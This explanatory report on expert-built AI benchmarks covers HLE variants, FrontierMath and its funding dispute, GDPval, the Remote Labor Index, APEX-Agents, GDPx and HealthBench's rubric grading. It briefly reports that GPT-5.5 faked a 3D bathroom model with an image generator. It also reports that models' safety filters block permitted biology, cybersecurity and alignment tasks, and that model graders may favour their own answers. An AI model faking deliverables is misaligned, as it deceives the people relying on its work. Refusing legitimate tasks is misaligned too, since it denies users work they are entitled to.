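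The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, which began as a copy of Humanity's Last Exam and has changed in response to community feedback, internal checks and outside experts. For the version of 17 September 2026, the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. They intend HLE-Rolling for use when leading models score as high on the original as its errors allow.

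HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it a weight of 10% in the Intelligence Index, the testing company's widely quoted composite score for models. Models write out their answers without tools, and a model grader checks whether each answer is equivalent to the key. About a quarter of the original benchmark was multiple choice, but HLE-Diamond drops the options, so models can't score by guessing among them.

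These versions are better tests than the original, but a score on "Humanity's Last Exam" can now come from any of several tests. The same model might score higher on HLE-Verified because its answers no longer conflict with a wrong answer key, and lower on HLE-Rolling because some of the questions are harder.

### How mathematicians built FrontierMath

A mathematician can often check whether an answer is right by working through a proof. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, made use of this when it introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 70 mathematicians from leading institutions took part, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning by language models. They wrote hundreds of original problems in fields such as number theory, algebraic geometry and category theory, many at research level.

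Each FrontierMath problem needed a definite answer that a program could check. The answer also had to be "guessproof", which ruled out yes-or-no answers and small whole numbers that a model might guess without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians reviewed the problems for correctness, ambiguity, ease of guessing and difficulty. For the hardest set, Tier 4, professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote 50 problems designed as short research projects. Epoch AI thought AI might not solve some of them for decades.

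Nearly all FrontierMath problems are secret, so that models cannot learn the answers in training and the test still measures mathematical ability. The writers signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them to keep the problems off email and shared online editors. Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot audit the answers as FutureHouse did for Humanity's Last Exam, so FrontierMath's reliability depends more on its own reviewers.

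### The dispute over OpenAI's funding

OpenAI announced a model called o3 on 20 December 2024 and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, far higher than earlier models had scored. On the same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know that OpenAI was involved. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained about this in a post on the forum LessWrong.

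Epoch AI then set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else.

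The holdout set was supposed to allow an independent check on OpenAI's scores. But Epoch AI was still finalising it in January, a month after OpenAI published its result for o3. According to Fortune (2025), Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said there was a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train its models on the problems. The critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

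Even if OpenAI kept its promise not to train on the problems, it would still have a less obvious advantage. A company that can run a test whenever it likes can try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. Its competitors can't do this because they see their results only when Epoch AI tests a finished model. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this or broke its promise. In Epoch AI's own rankings in September 2025, o3 was fifth, behind GPT-5 at 24.83%, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI did either, because a company can also raise a model's score by letting it compute for longer than an outside tester does.

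The contributors' separate complaint was about consent. Some might have refused to write problems for an AI company, or might have wanted the test to serve only as an outside warning of what models could do. Besiroglu apologised and said the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. Epoch AI later said that it had needed permission to name OpenAI but had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, and that it had told only some of them.

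Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they agreed to take part, and to disclose both publicly. This is a sensible minimum for any benchmark that relies on outside experts, because contributors lend their reputation as well as their knowledge, and readers will assume that a test written by 70 mathematicians is independent of the companies whose models it ranks.

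A benchmark's owner can limit a developer's access during testing, as Epoch AI did in a later test on Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes the system tested, which uses AI agents to help mathematicians. Epoch AI's staff typed in the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

### Scores in late 2026

All three exams have become much less useful for telling the best models apart. Scale Labs says frontier models match or exceed human performance on GPQA, and it no longer treats the exam as a strong signal of progress. Artificial Analysis has moved GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam to its list of legacy tests.

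The top score on the original 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam was 54.8%, plus or minus about two points, on Scale Labs' leaderboard in autumn 2026. The second-placed model scored 46.5%. When the benchmark came out, every model scored below 10%. The leaderboard also tracks calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. This was above 80 points for the early models and has fallen to 39 for the leader, but the runner-up is better calibrated, at 20.

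Scores rose fastest on FrontierMath. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model had reached 25% by September 2025. In the blind test in May 2026, the agent system solved 23 (48%) of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had not published. It had no limit on computation, so its score is not directly comparable with those of models tested under Epoch AI's usual conditions. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. He had expected 32% by the end of the year, though he was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters.

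The mathematicians who wrote the problems could judge how hard they were for other mathematicians, but had no special insight into how soon AI would solve them. The suggestion that some might remain unsolved for decades now looks much too cautious about AI progress.

### What an exam says about professional work

An expert-written exam can show that a model has knowledge and problem-solving ability that few people have. A model can't score 94% by guessing on problems with guessproof answers, and it is unlikely to have memorized the answers because the problems are secret. If a model scores poorly on a sound organic chemistry exam, a chemist has good reason to distrust its advice on the subject.

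A high score is weaker evidence about the rest of a chemist's job. Phan and colleagues partly accept this limit, saying that high accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions but not the ability to do research independently. The writer of a closed question has already decided what the problem is, which facts matter and what form the answer should take. Those decisions often take up much of an expert's time. MYCIN's blind test also left out this work, because the program received ready-made patient summaries.

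Requiring one defensible answer also excludes much of what professionals disagree about. MYCIN's raters, for example, were close to evenly split on about half of the prescriptions. GPQA Diamond requires every expert to arrive at the same answer, and a similar rule would have eliminated most of these cases. Excluding them would have been right for an exam, because they have no fair answer key, but doctors still have to choose a treatment in such cases.

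*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* objects that when mathematical benchmarks mark only the final answer, it is unclear how much they test reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut or an invalid argument. FrontierMath's design makes this harder but does not rule it out. Professional work requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, since a mathematician also needs a valid proof and a lawyer has to cite the right case.

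Humanity's Last Exam also covers subjects unevenly. Contributors chose their own topics, and about two-fifths of the questions are mathematical. No one sampled the questions from a list of what chemists or historians do, so the exam has low content validity as a test of any profession. The prizes rewarded questions that models failed, which favours obscure facts over the knowledge that practitioners use every day.

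Routine knowledge matters because professionals also have to get easy things right nearly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that ever harder tests measure the most a model can do and hide how often it fails at simple things. They wrote 544 prompts for tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average dropped to 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeated attempt and every closely related version of a task. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks on which a failure by a leading model would be surprising, so their figures probably overstate how often models fail at ordinary work. Still, an employer would worry about an accountant who solved research problems in mathematics but sometimes misread a column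 of figures, and none of the three exams could reveal that weakness. Detecting it requires tasks drawn from the work itself, like those OpenAI used to build GDPval.

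## Professionals set and judge office work: GDPval

GDPval is OpenAI's attempt to test AI models on office work instead of exam questions. The company released it in September 2025 with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to turn a price list into a quote for a customer. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim. People with experience in these jobs wrote the tasks and completed them. Others in the same occupation then compared that work with the models' attempts without being told which was which.

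### Choosing jobs by GDP, wages and tasks

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each accounted for more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they ranked occupations by the combined wages of their workers and kept the top five or so that people do mainly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations include software developers, editors, and audio and video technicians. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

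GDPval identified computer-based occupations using O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks, skills and activities in each occupation. GPT-4o labelled every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its total, weighted by each task's relevance, importance and frequency in O\*NET's surveys.

Because O\*NET describes what a job requires, it also allows a rough check of content validity. The 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, five per occupation, cover 25 of O\*NET's 35 skills and 26 of its 41 work activities, but only 208 of 1,470 specific tasks, or 14%. The first two figures are high partly because the categories are broad, such as "getting information".

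Patwardhan and colleagues also systematically left out manual work and anything that depends on talking to other people, personal data, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten know-how. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* points out that O\*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers. Drafting contracts suits GDPval well, but presenting evidence in court and supervising legal assistants do not fit its format.

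### Who wrote the tasks and who checked them

Contributors needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also needed a record of promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and each occupation had at least five contributors.

A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished document, spreadsheet, video or other product. OpenAI's models first screened each submission for problems such as missing files or a task that looked like five minutes' work, though writers could ignore the models' comments. Human review then had at least three stages:

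1. A generalist checked that the task met the project's rules.
2. Someone from the occupation judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given.
3. Another expert reviewer sent it back for changes until it was good enough.

Each task went through five human reviews on average. Most reviewers were task writers whose earlier work OpenAI's researchers had liked. Choosing them this way probably made the tasks more consistent, but it also meant the reviewers shared the researchers' idea of a good task.

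Experts rated the tasks 4.43 out of 5 for representativeness, 4.55 for quality and 3.20 for difficulty. The first two ratings are encouraging but unsurprising, since reviewers sent tasks back until they approved of them. The high average for representativeness also shows only that individual tasks are typical of the occupation, and half of the job can still be absent from a set of 30 typical tasks.

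People in the same occupation may also disagree about what work is typical. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director may spend the day on activities and equipment rentals, while someone at a city community center mostly schedules facilities and does paperwork. With only five public tasks per occupation, a few contributors' careers can determine how the benchmark represents the job.

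### Blind comparisons and their cost

For the 220 public tasks, graders from the relevant occupation saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables. They ranked the deliverables and explained their rankings in writing. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task, and three graders compared each attempt with the human's work, giving each model nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

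Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so the 1,980 comparisons needed to test one model took about 2,000 hours, close to a working year for one person. A grader's first review of a task averaged 109 minutes and cost $86 at the median wage for the occupation. At that rate, all the comparisons would cost about $170,000. This estimate probably overstates the time, since graders worked faster on tasks they already knew, and understates the pay, since people with 14 years' experience earn more than the median.

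Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in 2025. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human's. GPT-5 scored 39.0% and GPT-4o, released the year before, 12.5%. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders combine these qualities when they make a single choice between two deliverables, and they may weigh them differently.

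Formatting could affect the results. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. When OpenAI told the model to check its layout and wording more carefully, and used a model to select the best of four attempts, the squares disappeared and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Part of the gap between GPT-5 and the professionals therefore had little to do with professional knowledge, although it was reasonable for graders to penalise the squares because an employer would mind them too.

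The comparisons were also not fully blind. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues did not measure whether recognising a model affected graders' judgments.

### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues scored a comparison 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined the agreement between two graders with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ as

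$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a win and a tie count as half agreement. On average, the experts agreed 71% of the time by this measure.

GDPval does not correct for chance, arguing that Cohen's kappa is less suited to ordered scores like these. But a weighted form of kappa exists for ordered scores, and it can be roughly estimated. If graders prefer the human's work 55% of the time, prefer the model's 35% of the time, and call 10% ties, two graders choosing at random at those rates would agree 52.5% of the time. Agreement of 71% then gives a kappa of (0.71 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525), or about 0.39. This is higher than the rough 0.18 for MYCIN's raters but less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

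OpenAI also trained a model grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them 66% of the time, five points less than they agreed with each other. The gap is wider after correcting for chance agreement, since the grader's kappa would be about 0.28 at the same assumed rates. The grader was also less reliable on OpenAI's own strongest models, possibly because models tend to favour their own answers. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them properly, and it still recommends using human experts.

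### A second look at GPT-5's losses

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts in the occupation rate how bad GPT-5's failures were on the tasks it had lost. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar". About 29% were for bad or catastrophic work, including roughly 3% for catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new rater disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version.

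The 23% is better read as evidence of how often a verdict depends on the grader than as a correction to GPT-5's score. The experts looked again only at its losses, and a second look at its wins would presumably have reversed some of those too.

The severity ratings are useful because a win rate counts all losses equally. A firm can use an assistant whose reports are slightly duller than a colleague's, but even a few dangerous errors may make the assistant too risky to use without checking everything.

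That checking takes up most of the time a model saves. A human needed an average of 404 minutes per public task, while GPT-5 needed a few minutes. But if a professional spends 109 minutes reviewing the model's work and redoes the task whenever it falls short, the process is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. This calculation depends on how long professionals say their work takes. OpenAI's figures put the median public task at five hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses the same tasks, puts it at 2.34 hours. If the average human time were half of OpenAI's estimate and the review time stayed the same, trying GPT-5 first would have slowed the professional down.

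### Shorter prompts, worse results

Graders considered 89% of the prompts well specified, meaning they were about as clear and detailed as instructions at work. To test how much the models depended on this detail, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

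The experts may have specified the tasks more fully than they realised. Anyone who sets work for a stranger writes down things a colleague would already know or could find in an old email. GDPval's second review stage required this detail by checking whether another professional could complete the task from the written instructions alone. That requirement makes the grading fairer, but it also removes the work of finding out what the client wants.

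The experiment does not show how large this effect is. Patwardhan and colleagues ran it on an earlier version of the tasks, so the scores do not match the main results. They also report only GPT-5's performance on the short prompts. A professional who had never met the client might also have guessed the wrong format.

Work also continues after the deliverable is finished. One GDPval task is to build a tool that assesses the risk of applicants for federal grants. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that the grading covers the quality of the tool but not the grant review that would use it.

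Epoch AI tried to keep more of this context by testing models on its own staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the background themselves, and the staff held them to the same standards as a human colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A test like this is more realistic for one employer, but a result from one small research institute is weak evidence about how models would perform in hospitals or factories.

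### GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI also compared GDPval with two other benchmarks of paid work. The top scores on the three were very different in February 2026, partly because their builders had found the tasks in different ways.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses work that clients had already paid for. The researchers recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. They collected 550 projects this way, added a few from other sources and kept 240 in all. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the product that the professional delivered. The researchers considered organising the projects by O\*NET but found that it describes long-term occupations better than freelance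 jobs, so they used Upwork's categories.

Mazeika and colleagues filtered the authentic projects heavily, excluding jobs that require a team, contact with the client or a long wait for results, as well as anything raters could not open in a web viewer. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans towards animation, design, architecture and audio.

APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce tests and training data for AI developers. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, split equally among the three fields. The tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces, according to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026). The workplaces contain duplicate files, half-finished documents and material from unrelated projects, so the model has to find what it needs. The writers used language models to make the tasks harder,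 and Brand and Burnham could not tell how much less typical of real work this made the tasks.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Written by experts from their own work | Mostly past freelance projects | Written by experts, then made harder |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
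| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | Experts in the occupation | Trained raters and subject experts | A model grader with an expert rubric |
| What counts as success | At least as good as the human's work | At least as good, and acceptable to a client | Every criterion in the rubric met |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index to the length of the projects and models' general weakness at multimedia work. The test conditions lowered scores further. The first models had a one-hour limit and little relevant software, and later ones still lacked Photoshop and other standard programs.

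On GDPval, models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often on longer ones. But length may matter less than this result suggests. When the Center for AI Safety examined newer models' results on the Remote Labor Index, their success rate did not fall as projects took humans longer. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that take humans a long time, yet they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks a skilled person does quickly.

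The three percentages also shouldn't be compared directly, because the scoring rules differ. A GDPval deliverable can contain an error and still count as a success if the human's version is no better. An APEX-Agents answer fails if it misses any criterion, which a good banker might sometimes do too.

The Remote Labor Index also tried rubrics at first, but Mazeika and colleagues dropped them because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. Instead, three raters judge whether a reasonable client would accept the work, and the majority decides. This took each rater 11.4 minutes on average, compared with more than an hour on GDPval. Raters can quickly reject some failures, such as a corrupted file or a video that runs eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

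These raters agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but the higher figure is almost no evidence of how well they judged. The best model in 2025 succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and if individual raters accepted work about that rarely, they would agree about 95% of the time by chance. When the raters compared two models' attempts, choosing either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on acceptance to fall as models improved.

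### Scores since February 2026

The best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software and a limit of 24 hours per project probably account for some of the improvement. The organisation also tried a model grader calibrated on earlier results, but the grader gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human raters. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it, and a rater had to open the 3D file to notice.

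Progress on APEX-Agents is harder to follow because Mercor publishes more than one measure. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced the benchmark in January, the best model completed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt. Mercor later reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same measure. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% but doesn't state the measure, so that figure may not be comparable with the other two.

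In September Mercor released version 1.1, which adds messy communications that the model has to untangle. The same model would search for missing information in one run but not in the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, but it completed only 56.3% of tasks on all four attempts (Mercor, 2026).

GDPval scores no longer involve a comparison with people. Artificial Analysis runs the public tasks under the name GDPval-AA, and model graders compare the AI systems' deliverables with one another. The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess, where players gain points by beating others. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late 2026 with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Because the scale is anchored to a DeepSeek model at 1600, no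 one can tell from a rating whether a professional would have done better. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

Some evidence suggests that GDPval measures an ability that exams miss. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looked for groups of benchmarks on which the same models do well. GDPval ratings were closely related to other tests of work-like tasks (a loading of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match) and hardly at all to academic knowledge (0.13). This supports GDPval's construct validity, but the work-like tests also share a format in which models use tools over many steps, so skill with the tools could explain part of the result.

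### Whether to choose domains by share of GDP

In *GDPx*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reject GDPval's way of choosing what to test. They call it a mistake to choose domains by share of GDP or from O\*NET's list of occupations. They argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where advanced models bring high returns, and that benchmarks should concentrate on those. They also consider GDPval's tasks too easy for current models, since OpenAI designed them before AI agents were in wide use.

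Fourteen specialist companies supplied the 206 tasks in GDPx, which cover 11 domains, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance and law. It excludes government, real estate and insurance by design. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 12%. Some models lose points because their safety filters block work in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Nearly every model scores zero in finance and law, so those tasks don't yet distinguish better models from worse ones.

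The main reason to sample the whole economy is that existing benchmarks cover little of it. Mercor compared 29 benchmarks with O\*NET and counted a task as covered if at least five benchmark prompts matched it. By that standard, the benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, from 208 of 923 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Coverage was better in occupations with large total wages. For example, many prompts matched lawyers' tasks, but almost none matched those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

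Mercor sells expert-made tasks, so it benefits from finding gaps. Its list also leaves out many benchmarks, including those that models have already mastered, and a language model did the matching. Mercor calls the results provisional and says they understate coverage. But even if the true coverage were several times higher, most occupations would still lack a serious test.

GDPval reduces this problem only a little, because it too favours occupations with large total wages. It also gives every occupation the same number of tasks, whatever its size, so its mix of tasks does not reflect each occupation's share of the economy. Other groups have begun to cover occupations that GDPval leaves out. *Joules-to-GDP* introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers.

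Kan and colleagues' choice makes sense for a developer or investor who wants to compare the strongest models on lucrative work. It is less suitable for studying which workers AI could affect, because it relies on a forecast of where AI will be valuable. For example, if models became very good at processing insurance claims, GDPx would not measure the improvement. Their complaint about difficulty is a separate issue from this choice, because experienced insurers and civil servants could write harder tasks too.

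## Physicians grade medical answers: HealthBench

GDPval's experts have to grade every new model's answers. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians instead wrote down in advance what an answer to each question should and shouldn't contain. An AI model checks new answers against their lists, so developers can test any number of models without hiring more physicians.

HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 conversations with members of the public or health professionals, in 49 languages and 26 specialties. Most are realistic simulations, which came from synthetic generation and from people deliberately trying to expose models' weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare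 with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes, such as emergencies, global health or handling uncertainty.

The rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Nearly all of them are specific to one conversation and were written for it by a physician. Another 34, the "consensus" criteria, recur across conversations. OpenAI attached one of these to a conversation only if at least two-thirds of the physicians consulted agreed it was relevant.

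### From criteria to a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the negative ones describe things an answer should not do. The model grader, GPT-4.1, decides separately for each criterion whether the answer meets it. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met, positive and negative}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose a 70-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner writes that she hit her head an hour ago and has a headache, and asks what to do. A physician might write the five criteria below, and two models might answer as shown.

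| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to get urgent medical assessment | +10 | Met | Met |
| Lists warning signs such as vomiting and confusion | +6 | Met | Met |
| Asks which blood thinner she takes | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that bleeding can appear hours later | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Says ibuprofen is safe with her medicine | −8 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | **16/25 = 64%** | **17/25 = 68%** |

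Answer B scores higher because its other points outweigh the penalty for its dangerous advice about ibuprofen, which makes bleeding more likely. Most doctors would probably prefer answer A. A physician can prevent this result by giving the error a larger penalty, but the maximum penalty is 10 points, and a long rubric can offer many more positive points than that.

Once physicians have written the rubrics, people with no medical training can use them. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and graded the AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. Their coders had no clinical expertise, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 apply the physicians' 41,180 criteria. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Among summaries whose rubric listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% made that claim.

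OpenAI's o3 scored 60% when the benchmark came out, nearly twice the 32% scored by GPT-4o from August 2024. OpenAI also had physicians write answers, which scored lower than those of o3 and GPT-4.1. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* notes OpenAI's caveat that doctors don't normally write chat replies to patients. The scoring rule may also have lowered the physicians' scores, because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria and busy doctors write short ones.

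### Checking the model grader

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4.1 applies the criteria as doctors would by having physicians mark answers against the 34 consensus criteria and comparing their marks with GPT-4.1's. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 of these examples. They measured agreement with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, so a grader can't score well by marking everything as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against one another.

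This result is more reassuring about the grader than about the accuracy of its marks, because the grader only had to match physicians who often disagreed with each other. The check also left out the criteria written for single conversations, which make up about 86% of the criteria attached to HealthBench questions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that conversation-specific criteria are easier to apply than consensus criteria. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had several models grade the same answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 87.6% of the marks for conversation-specific criteria but only 70.7% for consensus criteria. Physicians may show the same pattern, though two models can agree and both be wrong.

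### Where physicians disagree

OpenAI published the physicians' marks, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) used them in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* to look for the causes of disagreement. The data contain 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. In each judgement, a physician marked whether one answer in one conversation met one criterion. Each combination of conversation, answer and criterion is a case, and 94.1% of the 29,511 cases have marks from exactly two physicians.

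The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and marked 77% of criteria as met. Together, these rates give a kappa of roughly 0.36, close to the estimate for GDPval's graders.

Borgohain and Mariathas then calculated what share of the variance in the marks came from each possible source. The paper calls these shares ICCs, but they don't measure how reliable the raters are.

| Source | Share of variance in marks |
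|---|---|
| Which physician gave the mark | 2.4% |
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Everything else about the particular case | 81.8% |

The first share is small because few physicians were consistently harsh or lenient. Seven were unusual, but removing their marks lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. A benchmark builder would therefore gain little from looking for bad raters or adjusting for strictness, at least with a panel like this one.

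The second share shows that some criteria are harder to meet than others, which is weak evidence about disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed splits between physicians instead of marks, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance. Criteria that call for a value judgement produced slightly more splits than factual ones. Rewording them might help, but the wording and length measures together explained only about 1% of the variation, so better drafting alone is unlikely to make physicians agree.

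Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise from physicians reacting differently to particular cases and from individual physicians being inconsistent. But their calculation has no separate term for the answer, so the remainder also includes differences in quality that both physicians noticed, as when one answer sends a patient to hospital and another doesn't.

The split rate gives a rough estimate of the proportions. When two people mark yes or no, the variance within a case averages half the split rate, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement of every kind accounts for about 62% of it. Strictness accounts for 2.4%, which leaves about 60% for other disagreement. The remaining 22 or so points of the 81.8% are differences between answers that the physicians agreed on.

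Even 60% is a lot, and nobody can say how much of it comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with abnormal but non-cancerous cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Giving physicians some repeat cases would add little to the cost of any benchmark. If physicians often contradict themselves, averaging more raters will produce a steadier mark, but if each is consistent and they differ from one another, more raters will mainly show how divided the profession is.

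### Borderline answers, missing context and specialty

Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality, measured by the share of marks that were "met". Among answers they passed almost unanimously, they split on only 1.9% of cases. This is partly arithmetic, since an answer that nearly everyone passes can have few splits. The pattern remained when Borgohain and Mariathas left the case being examined out of the quality measure, but it then explained only 3% of the variation.

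Builders could pay for a third and fourth opinion on borderline answers and accept one or two on the rest. They would need people to mark the answers first to find the borderline ones, because attempts to predict splits from the text did little better than chance. A practical rule would be to start with two physicians and add more whenever they disagree. HealthBench mostly didn't do this, and most of its splits are one against one, with no majority to settle which mark should stand.

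Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and of what kind. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 cases:

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Medical knowledge itself is unsettled | 13.4% | 1.01 |
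| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Surprisingly, the physicians disagreed no more when the medicine was unsettled, although MYCIN's raters had disagreed widely over hard infections. This is likely because MYCIN's raters were judging a choice of drug. Physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a good answer includes a caveat that the evidence is unclear.

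Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that benchmark builders should fill the gaps in their scenarios. That would probably make marking more consistent. But patients often leave out facts, and one of HealthBench's seven themes, the one with the highest disagreement (30.0%), tests whether a model notices and asks about them. A scenario that supplied the missing facts would no longer test that skill, and GDPval's detailed prompts have the same problem. In such cases, a criterion that names the fact the model should ask for may work better.

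The remedy also has a limited effect. The uncertainty labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in splits, and the criteria for conversations with missing context may have been harder to judge anyway.

Finally, physicians disagreed about as often when marking cases in their own specialty as when marking others. This is weak evidence, because the data don't include the physicians' specialties. Borgohain and Mariathas used a model to assign a specialty to each conversation, then guessed each physician's specialty from the cases they had marked. On average, the guessed specialty covered only 42% of a physician's cases. A real benefit from matching specialists to cases could easily have gone undetected, so builders have no reason yet to stop matching them. They should record each rater's specialty so that the benefit can be tested properly.

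### Errors inserted into good answers

In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether HealthBench's criteria cover the mistakes that matter, whereas the findings above concern whether physicians agree on the criteria they are given. They took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert a single error into each, leaving the rest almost unchanged. They then used GPT-4.1 to grade both versions against the original rubric. If the rubric covers the error, the altered answer should score lower.

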